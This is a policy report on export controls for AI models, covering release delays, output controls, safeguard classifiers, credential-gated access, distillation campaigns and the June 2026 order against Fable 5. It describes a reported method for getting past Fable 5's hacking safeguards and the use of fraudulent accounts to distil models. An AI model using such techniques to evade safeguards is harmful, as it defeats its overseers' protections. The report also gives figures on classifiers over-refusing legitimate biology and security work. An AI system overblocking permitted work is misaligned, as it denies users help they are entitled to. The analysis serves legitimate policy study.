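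| Delay | 20 patches a month | 100 a month | 300 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,499 | 1,499 | 1,499 |
| Two weeks | 1,489 | 1,449 | 1,349 |
| Four months | 1,419 | 1,099 | 299 |
| Six months | 1,379 | 899 | 0 |

A six-month delay leaves time to fix only 8 per cent of the flaws at the slowest patching rate, but all of them at the fastest. Paying more people to write and check patches can therefore achieve more than extending the delay. A two-week pause like Z.ai's leaves little time for patching, though it gives testers a chance to find a reason not to publish at all.

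The table simplifies a good deal. Most of the flaws are not working exploits, as Krikorian notes, and attackers will find others that are not on the list. A patch also protects only those who install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, through computers whose owners had not applied the patch. A published patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

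Biological defences usually take longer to build than software patches. A new vaccine factory or a law on screening DNA orders is unlikely to be ready within six months, so delaying a model's release by six months mainly postpones the risk. The delay may still be worthwhile, particularly if governments start work on these defences immediately.

Krikorian concludes that a control can add friction and gain time, but that friction is not safety. That criticism is fair when a control has no plan for using the time. A government that restricts publication should decide in advance what it wants defenders to finish, pay for the work, and keep testing the best open-weight models from abroad. Once one of them matches the restricted model in the ability that caused the concern, there is little reason to keep the restriction.

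## Controlling what users obtain through a model's answers

An export licence for a chemical covers a known quantity of something that already exists, sent to a known buyer. A hosted model open to the public composes a new answer to each request, so the company running it cannot declare in advance what information will leave the server or who will receive it.

The closest precedent for controlling a model's answers is the control of advice from consulting engineers. Export rules already cover technical assistance, such as instructions and advice, so an engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign client may need a licence. But an engineer has a few clients, usually knows who they are, and can refuse a job that seems odd. The provider of a popular model has millions of users and may know little more about them than an email address.

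The same answer can also be harmless or harmful depending on who asks for it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, and someone who intends harm might ask in the same words. Reading the request more carefully doesn't establish who is asking or why, because the user can claim any purpose.

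### Whether an answer can be controlled information

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, and the Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods.

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Law Reform Institute article in Just Security, argues that export controls already apply to what a model writes. The ITAR define technical data as information for designing, developing, producing or operating a defence article, regardless of who or what produced the information.

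The argument is a little harder to make under the EAR. The statute that authorizes them defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, but the regulations use the narrower word "required", as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is also more cautious than Just Security. He distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on any access to it, and says only that the definition "arguably" covers outputs.

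The Law Reform Institute also tested whether models produce such information. It worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items the ITAR cover, and asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of defence article. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined user could probably obtain more.

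The test did not include building the items to check whether the answers were correct, and a design with one wrong dimension may be useless. The institute calls the result a proof of concept. It has not named the categories, to avoid giving readers a guide, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The test also does not show how often models give such answers or how much those answers would help a foreign weapons programme that employs its own engineers.

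A developer can argue that models learn largely from public text, and that both sets of rules exclude published information. Just Security gives three reasons why this defence won't always succeed. First, a model can combine scattered facts into a design that no source contained. Second, under the ITAR, information counts as published only if it is available through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research, so a fact found on an obscure website may not qualify. Third, an answer to one person is not a publication. The first reason matters most in practice, and it resembles the government's argument about Phil Karn's disk. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to show that a particular answer goes beyond everything already published.

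One legal advantage of treating each answer as the controlled item is that an answer plainly reaches the user who asked for it, and export law often depends on whether somebody has "released" technology to a foreign person. The drawback, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that the government could penalise a company for a particular answer but could not use the same theory to restrict the whole model beforehand. This is because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer that no one has requested yet is only potential access. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models named the models, not particular outputs.

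The Constitution may also limit such controls. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give a model's outputs some degree of protection. Reading export rules broadly could also hinder safety work. Developers need biosecurity experts to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, but many leading experts are foreign nationals, and Lawfare warns that American export law can restrict sharing certain biological information with them even within the United States.

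### Who exports an answer

When Boeing ships aircraft parts abroad, Boeing is the exporter and is legally responsible for the export. When a user in China asks an American model for a controlled design, the user is the recipient, and Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access. The EAR define an exporter partly by the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and the developer decides who gets an account and which safeguards run. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be liable for an export it did not intend. Even if a user tricked the model, the company would not automatically escape liability.

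An older government opinion on cloud computing supports the opposite conclusion. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that a provider of computing capacity does not become the exporter of data that customers produce with it. The exporter has to act with the authority of a party that gets the main benefit from the transaction, and here that party is the customer. The exporter also has to be in the United States, so a foreign customer can't be the exporter either. The opinion therefore seems to allow for data exports that have no exporter.

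An AI developer that hosts a model has a weaker case than the cloud providers of 2009 for saying that it only rents out processing. Those providers' customers supplied their own data, and the company that asked for the opinion had told the Bureau that providers could not see what their customers were running. The AI developer supplies the system that composes the answer, and often runs classifiers on both the request and the answer. In this it resembles the consulting engineer more than a company that rents out computers. When Just Security's article appeared, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

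The 2009 opinion also describes a rule that regulators could apply to a hosted model without deciding whether an answer is an item. An American company needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries, even if the service is outside the EAR. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will help in this way. However, a developer that watches its users closely is more likely to know what they are doing, and so more likely to be liable. A government that wants developers to monitor misuse should therefore protect those that do it in good faith and report what they find.

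Even a developer that accepts the role of exporter cannot classify information and check who receives it as exporters normally do. Classifying a piece of technical information takes an expert hours, but a model answers in seconds. Whether the information can be shared legally also depends on who the user is and where they are, and users can lie about both. The same information might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, but showing it to a South African in the United States could be a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Sending it to a Russian in Russia might be illegal.

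Blocking every subject on the control lists would avoid violations, but it would stop the model from answering questions on much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, which Chinese competitors would still answer. Just Security proposes that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, tolerate some errors, and consider what foreign models already provide. According to Just Security, companies can handle their own foreign employees with the plans that universities and defence contractors use, which combine staff screening, security measures and logs of who used what.

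### Safeguard classifiers and the safety margin

Developers already filter answers, mostly to prevent serious misuse rather than to comply with export law. One tool is a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers combine it with other measures, such as training the main model to refuse dangerous requests and reviewing usage patterns afterwards.

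Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers that guard against hacking. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble the ambiguous ones. Anthropic calls this extra zone the safety margin. A harmful request that looks more innocent than it is may still fall inside the margin and be blocked.

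Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user often still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The company offered Mythos 5, a second version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report prompted the June order. Anthropic judged that the method had reached only into the margin. It tested weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 from China, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic was assessing its own product, however, and Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the breach as far more serious. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier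 that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The disagreement arose partly because the industry had no common scale for grading such failures. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would grade a bypass by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools do, how many harmful tasks it opens up, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide which failures justify suspending a service and which only need a repair.

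The burden on legitimate users depends on what they use the model for. Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new safeguards catch as many dangerous requests as the old ones, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary.

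### What small error rates add up to

Suppose that a hosted model receives 100 million requests a day and that 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the benign ones. These are invented figures. The day's harmful requests number

100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000,

of which the classifier blocks 990 and lets 10 through. It also blocks

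99,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 500,000

benign requests. The harmful share of everything it blocks is therefore

990 ÷ (990 + 500,000) ≈ 0.2 per cent,

or roughly one blocked request in 500.

The classifier in this example is accurate by most standards, but nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless because harmful requests are so rare. A developer can adjust it to block more or fewer requests, and the table shows what might happen at two other hypothetical settings.

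| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests blocked | Harmful ones that pass each day | Benign ones stopped each day | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 90% | 0.05% | 100 | 50,000 | 1 in 57 |
| Medium margin | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 500,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Large margin | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 5 million | 1 in 5,000 |

Going from the medium to the large margin stops nine more harmful requests a day, but also 4.5 million more benign ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It plainly isn't worthwhile to prevent help with a phishing email, but it might be to prevent help with a pandemic virus, although the person would still have to do laboratory work before anyone was in danger.

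Customs officers can resolve a false alarm by opening the crate, but a person reviewing a blocked request sees the same ambiguous words that the classifier saw. Reviewing every blocked request at the medium setting would also take more than 1,000 people a day, assuming each spends one minute per request and so gets through 480 in an eight-hour day.

Wrongful blocks can also be concentrated in a few fields, which an overall error rate of 0.5 per cent does not show. If 1 per cent of all requests concern biology or computer security, and all the wrongful blocks fall on them, the classifier stops half of the legitimate requests in those fields. Virologists might give up on the model because of safeguards that users in other fields would never notice.

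A provider can detect misuse better if it looks at accounts as well as single requests. Someone with a dangerous project usually needs many answers, and a reviewer can learn more from several blocked requests on one account than from a single one. But the virologist's account will also have many blocked requests, so the provider still needs to know something about the person using it.

### Matching credentials to categories of output

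Wybitul proposes getting that information from outside the conversation. The provider would sort outputs into categories, such as advanced virology, and decide in advance what proof of identity or affiliation each category requires. A classifier would detect the category while the model was answering. If the user had the right credential, the answer would continue. Otherwise, the system would stop and explain which credential was missing. Everyday questions would need no credential, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

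Wybitul suggests starting with only two categories. Users asking about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would have to prove that they belong to a recognised institution. An outside company would check this by confirming an official email address and asking the institution. Everything else would stay open. In borderline cases, the model would answer and the system would keep a fuller record for later review.

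This resembles the American pathogen rules, and it could prevent many of the wrongful blocks in the example above. If credentialed users send 80 per cent of the 500,000 benign requests that the classifier blocks each day, letting those through would leave 100,000 wrongful blocks. But if credentialed users also send 1 per cent of the 1,000 harmful requests, those ten would now pass. About ten of the remaining 990 would still get past the classifier, so the number of harmful requests that succeed would double to about 20. The ten from credentialed users would also come from people with unusual skill and access to equipment.

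A credential shows who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. If that is right, the sender would have passed any credential check. A credentialed user can also forward an answer to someone who has no credential. Logging helps investigators trace a leak, but it can't retrieve text that has already been shared.

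Somebody also has to decide which institutions qualify, a problem that helped defeat the plan to restrict the bird flu papers. A provider can at least revise its list after launch, but independent researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries are likely to have the most trouble qualifying. Wybitul acknowledges unequal access, loss of privacy and extra friction as drawbacks of the scheme.

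Detecting the category is also difficult, because a classifier has to be small to be fast, and a small classifier may miss what a much more capable model is conveying. Wybitul suggests building the detector into the model. During training, one small part of the model would learn only from, say, virology texts, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever that part became active. Researchers have tried the underlying technique in smaller models, but when Wybitul wrote, nobody had shown that it works in a large one.

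### Distillation as a partial copy

The controls described so far depend on whether an answer is dangerous to give to a particular person. Distillation can be a problem even when every answer is harmless. A developer that trains a weaker model on enough of a stronger model's answers gets a partial copy of the stronger model, even though its weights never leave the server.

Companies also regularly distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run. The controversy is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

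The most detailed public account by a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. Most of the exchanges went to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on abilities such as programming, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

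These volumes are small next to the model itself. If each exchange returned 5 kilobytes of text, 16 million of them would come to

16,000,000 × 5,000 bytes = 80 gigabytes,

less than a tenth of the one-terabyte file in the earlier examples. The limit on outgoing data that would slow a thief of the weights is therefore little use here. At one megabyte a second, 80 gigabytes would pass in less than a day, and the data would look like what the company sells.

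Anthropic says that a single request from such a campaign may look innocent, but that huge numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few abilities reveal it. A content filter won't detect this pattern, so a provider has to compare requests across accounts. The company also reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. Anyone designing a credential scheme should expect the same, since fraudsters gain the most by faking accounts with special privileges.

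### The dispute over the evidence

In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Until then, the debate had relied on disclosures by the companies whose models had been targeted. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions against the companies responsible, but conceded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

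On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further, issuing a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They said that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3, but acknowledged that distillation also has legitimate uses. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* adds that the agencies said billions of tokens had been extracted since 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

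China rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington was politicising. The ministry had answered a similar charge about Kimi K3 in July. In that statement, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also calling distillation widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, because companies distil their own models, but the second is not evidence for the first.

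The evidence that large distillation campaigns took place is fairly strong. Anthropic says that it traced the accounts through technical records, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers, and that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own systems. OpenAI has separately reported signs that DeepSeek was trying to distil its models. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much less well supported. To establish it, one would need to know what the companies did with the answers and how their models would have turned out without them, and an American provider can't learn either from its server records.

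The dates give some reason for doubt in the case of Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so if the accusation is correct, it had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before the launch. Fable 5 may have improved Kimi K3 in the last stages of training, but it can hardly have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities.

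### What a distilled copy is worth

Distilling a model gives a developer less than stealing its weights, which would give it the whole model. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes the White House's April memo as saying that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the memo, added that developers should have little confidence in models built on "such fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He was partly trying to discourage these developers, but there is a technical reason to expect gaps, because a distilled model learns from the answers its developer collected and may do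 badly on problems unlike the ones those answers cover.

Besides the answers, the copier also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. A leading developer may therefore keep part of its advantage even if a control fails to stop distillation, but not if a control fails to stop the theft of the weights.

A model distilled from another model's answers may be less capable than the original but more dangerous in some respects. The original's classifiers run on its provider's servers and do not carry over, and Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack its other protections too. A regulator also can't assume that a provider has contained a capability by blocking every answer that would be dangerous by itself. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless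 outputs from a safeguarded model closed about 40 per cent of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading one in a hazardous field.

### Rules that could reach distillation

Neither of the two obvious definitions of the controlled item, a model's weights or its outputs, covers distillation. The weights stay where they are, and no single answer has to contain controlled information.

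The US government could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because access makes distillation possible. This argument would probably fail, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. American law does not treat giving a foreign person inside the country the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release of the model.

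Lawmakers have instead targeted the companies that distil models. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify those responsible within 180 days and publish their names. The Commerce Department would then consider adding them to its list of restricted foreign companies, and the president could freeze their assets. Targeting companies avoids having to classify answers, but it depends on reliable attribution and could burden American cloud companies and firms that have built products on the accused developers' open-weight models.

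Providers can act sooner against distillation by sharing what they observe. They already have a forum for this, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that they were still sharing little about distillation in April because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. The US antitrust agencies issued a short policy statement in 2014 that removed a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information, and they could do the same for distillation without waiting for Congress.

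## Deciding who may use a hosted model, and from where

The provider of a hosted model can refuse particular users as well as dangerous requests. Export licensing has always worked largely by choosing recipients, so an officer may approve a corrosion-resistant pump for a dairy but not for a weapons laboratory. A model's provider usually knows less about its customers than a pump maker does, but it can end a customer's access after the sale.

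### How officials check a shipment and its buyer

Besides a licence application, the authority may ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer or its government states who will use the goods and where. The certificate often includes a promise not to pass the goods on without permission. Officials check everyone involved against lists of restricted companies and information from their intelligence services.

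The exporter then declares the shipment to customs. In the United States the declaration for licensed goods includes the licence number, so an officer can compare the paperwork with the crate. Officials sometimes visit the buyer later to see whether the goods are still there.

Dealers can forge certificates. In 1997 and 1998, they used false papers from Togo to buy Bulgarian weapons for UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. But moving the weapons took dozens of cargo flights, and United Nations investigators later traced them.

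None of these checks applies when somebody in Jakarta sends a question to a model in Virginia. The model stays on its server and returns a few kilobytes of text within seconds, so nobody files a declaration and there is no shipment to inspect. A provider could ask a large corporate customer to sign something like an end-user certificate, but it can't negotiate one with each of the millions of people who sign up with an email address.

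Resale makes the user harder to identify. When a software company builds a hosted model into its own product, all of its customers' requests reach the model's provider under the software company's name, so the provider doesn't know who sent them.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the United States tried to directly control who could use a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access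 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. Rozenshtein notes that the Bureau had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

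Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. A chemical company that received a similar letter could have stopped foreign shipments and kept supplying American buyers, because it already had their names and addresses.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department sent a second letter. Mayer Brown reports that the letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. On the same day another developer announced a similar restriction, which it said the government had requested. It was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names the government knew.

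The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the method Amazon had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

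Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. By its account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

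The company also pointed to testing before launch, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic accepted that somebody probably would eventually, but argued that if a narrow failure were generally enough to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new releases would stop.

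The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of this demonstration. Anthropic named the models that could do the same thing, so others can check part of its claim, whereas the government published no technical findings. Anthropic also says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But officials may reasonably have feared that a method that worked on a small task would also work on a more harmful one, and a single demonstration can't rule that out.

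Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. An American criminal could use the same method, while the order excluded foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that people born abroad make up as much as 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories.

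### Whether access is an export

American export law covers sending an item abroad and, under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a file of controlled weights, she has probably received the technology. It is much less clear what a Canadian customer has received after asking a hosted version of the model to check a spreadsheet.

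The important question is whether answering a user's request "releases" the model. In a 2016 rule cited by Harvard Law Review, the Bureau said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because the person may learn nothing about the technology inside it. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so according to the essay, it is a considerable stretch to say that answering a request releases the model.

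The Bureau had taken a similar position on cloud services in three advisory opinions, which covered rented computing capacity (2009), foreign staff who administer a provider's systems (2011) and software that customers use online (2014). According to Mayer Brown's summary, the opinions mean that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the Bureau's website when it issued the June letter, and companies had relied on them for years.

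The letter cited two sources of authority. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for such a concern, but knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on that basis.

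It is uncertain whether the letter covered remote use. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank on AI policy, points out that the letter referred to sending or taking the model out of the United States, which could mean just the transfer of its weights. Anthropic evidently took the letter to cover ordinary customers, and Mayer Brown reads it the same way. This doubt would not arise with a shipment of pumps, because the company would know which act it had to stop.

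An order covering only the weights would have affected foreign employees with access to the files, but not customers. The Harvard Law Review essay also describes a plausible defence for Anthropic, the exemption for widely disseminated software. That defence seems weaker for a hosted model, because the public can use the software but cannot obtain a copy.

Other parts of American law do regulate remote services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, cover some cloud services. But the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the essay, the Commerce Department also probably cannot simply borrow the Treasury's broader powers.

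### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. The company argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the statute.

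Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether using a hosted model is an export. A later challenger would also face a statute that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review.

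Companies still have to plan for a similar order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need nationality-based controls on who uses their AI systems. Mayer Brown suggests that the government could make this planning easier by publishing technical criteria for the models that concern it, using a temporary category on the control list. Unlike a letter, which applies only to the company that receives it, a published entry would apply to every developer.

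### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. A chip in a Malaysian data centre can train a model for a customer in Beijing without crossing a border. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would raise its supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent.

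The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It has since gone to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The committee also has a narrower Senate version, *S. 3519* (2025), with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The Senate had not voted by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

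The two versions differ in which services they cover, as IAPS explains.

| What the customer rents | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on which it runs its own software | Covered | Covered |
| A managed service for training or running models | Appears to be covered | Not covered |
| A finished application, such as a hosted model | Appears to be covered | Not covered |

The House version would therefore provide much of the authority for an order like the one in June, although its sponsors were thinking of chips. It would not restrict anything by itself, because the Bureau would still have to write rules on which items, users and countries to control. IAPS recommends adding managed services to the Senate version, because a company that cannot rent bare machines could train its model on a managed service instead. IAPS leaves open whether to include finished applications,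 but says that Congress should set careful limits if it includes them.

Mayer Brown infers from the bill that Congress thought the Bureau lacked power over remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law simply to settle a doubt about existing law.

A smaller proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Two members of the House introduced it on 26 June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

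### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department restricted access to rented chips before Congress acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The restriction also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

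The rule avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, because it covers the export of the chip, a physical item. Renting out the chip's computing power is only the use that makes that export require a licence. The rule therefore doesn't reach chips that stay in the United States, so the Remote Access Security Act would still add something for data centres there.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

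12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That many chips would take about 37 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run, which used 246 million H100 hours. But they could run 47 copies of a one-trillion-parameter model at sixteen chips each. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use but rules out frontier training. The rule also counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large job between two linked buildings.

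Data centres have to do much of the checking. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the legal dispute over remote use continues.

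### China's draft controls

China set a different boundary when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers.

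Under this draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on a server in Singapore, but not to answer a Singaporean's questions from a server in Shanghai. This rule is easier to apply than the American order because it depends on where the model is, so the company does not have to find out its users' nationality. The company can also keep selling to foreigners, and the model stays on machines that Chinese authorities can inspect.

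An export control of this kind does not stop foreigners from obtaining harmful answers, or from collecting enough harmless ones to distil the model. China could address these risks through other rules. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### What a host can see and withdraw

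The provider of a hosted model processes every request, so it can record which account sent the request, when, from what network address, and what the model answered. A chemical company, by contrast, may learn from an inspector years after a delivery that the buyer resold the chemicals, and by then they may be gone.

Keeping the records is cheap. If a provider answers 100 million requests a day and each answer takes up 5 kilobytes, thirty days of answers come to

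100,000,000 × 5,000 bytes × 30 = 15 terabytes,

which fits on a single large hard disk. Requests with long documents attached take more space, but storage is unlikely to be the main expense. The larger cost is to the customers, whose confidential work stays on the provider's machines. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate ways past the safeguards, and acknowledged that this carried real costs with customers.

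A 30-day limit also restricts what investigators can find. If somebody misuses an account for ten weeks before the provider notices, the records of the first six weeks are gone. A provider could keep records of suspicious accounts for longer and delete the rest sooner, but it would then depend on its first judgement of which accounts are suspicious.

The host can also end a customer's access without the customer's cooperation. In June this took Anthropic only hours, far less time than any recall of a physical product. The host can instead take smaller steps, such as slowing an account, closing one function, or asking for more information before continuing service.

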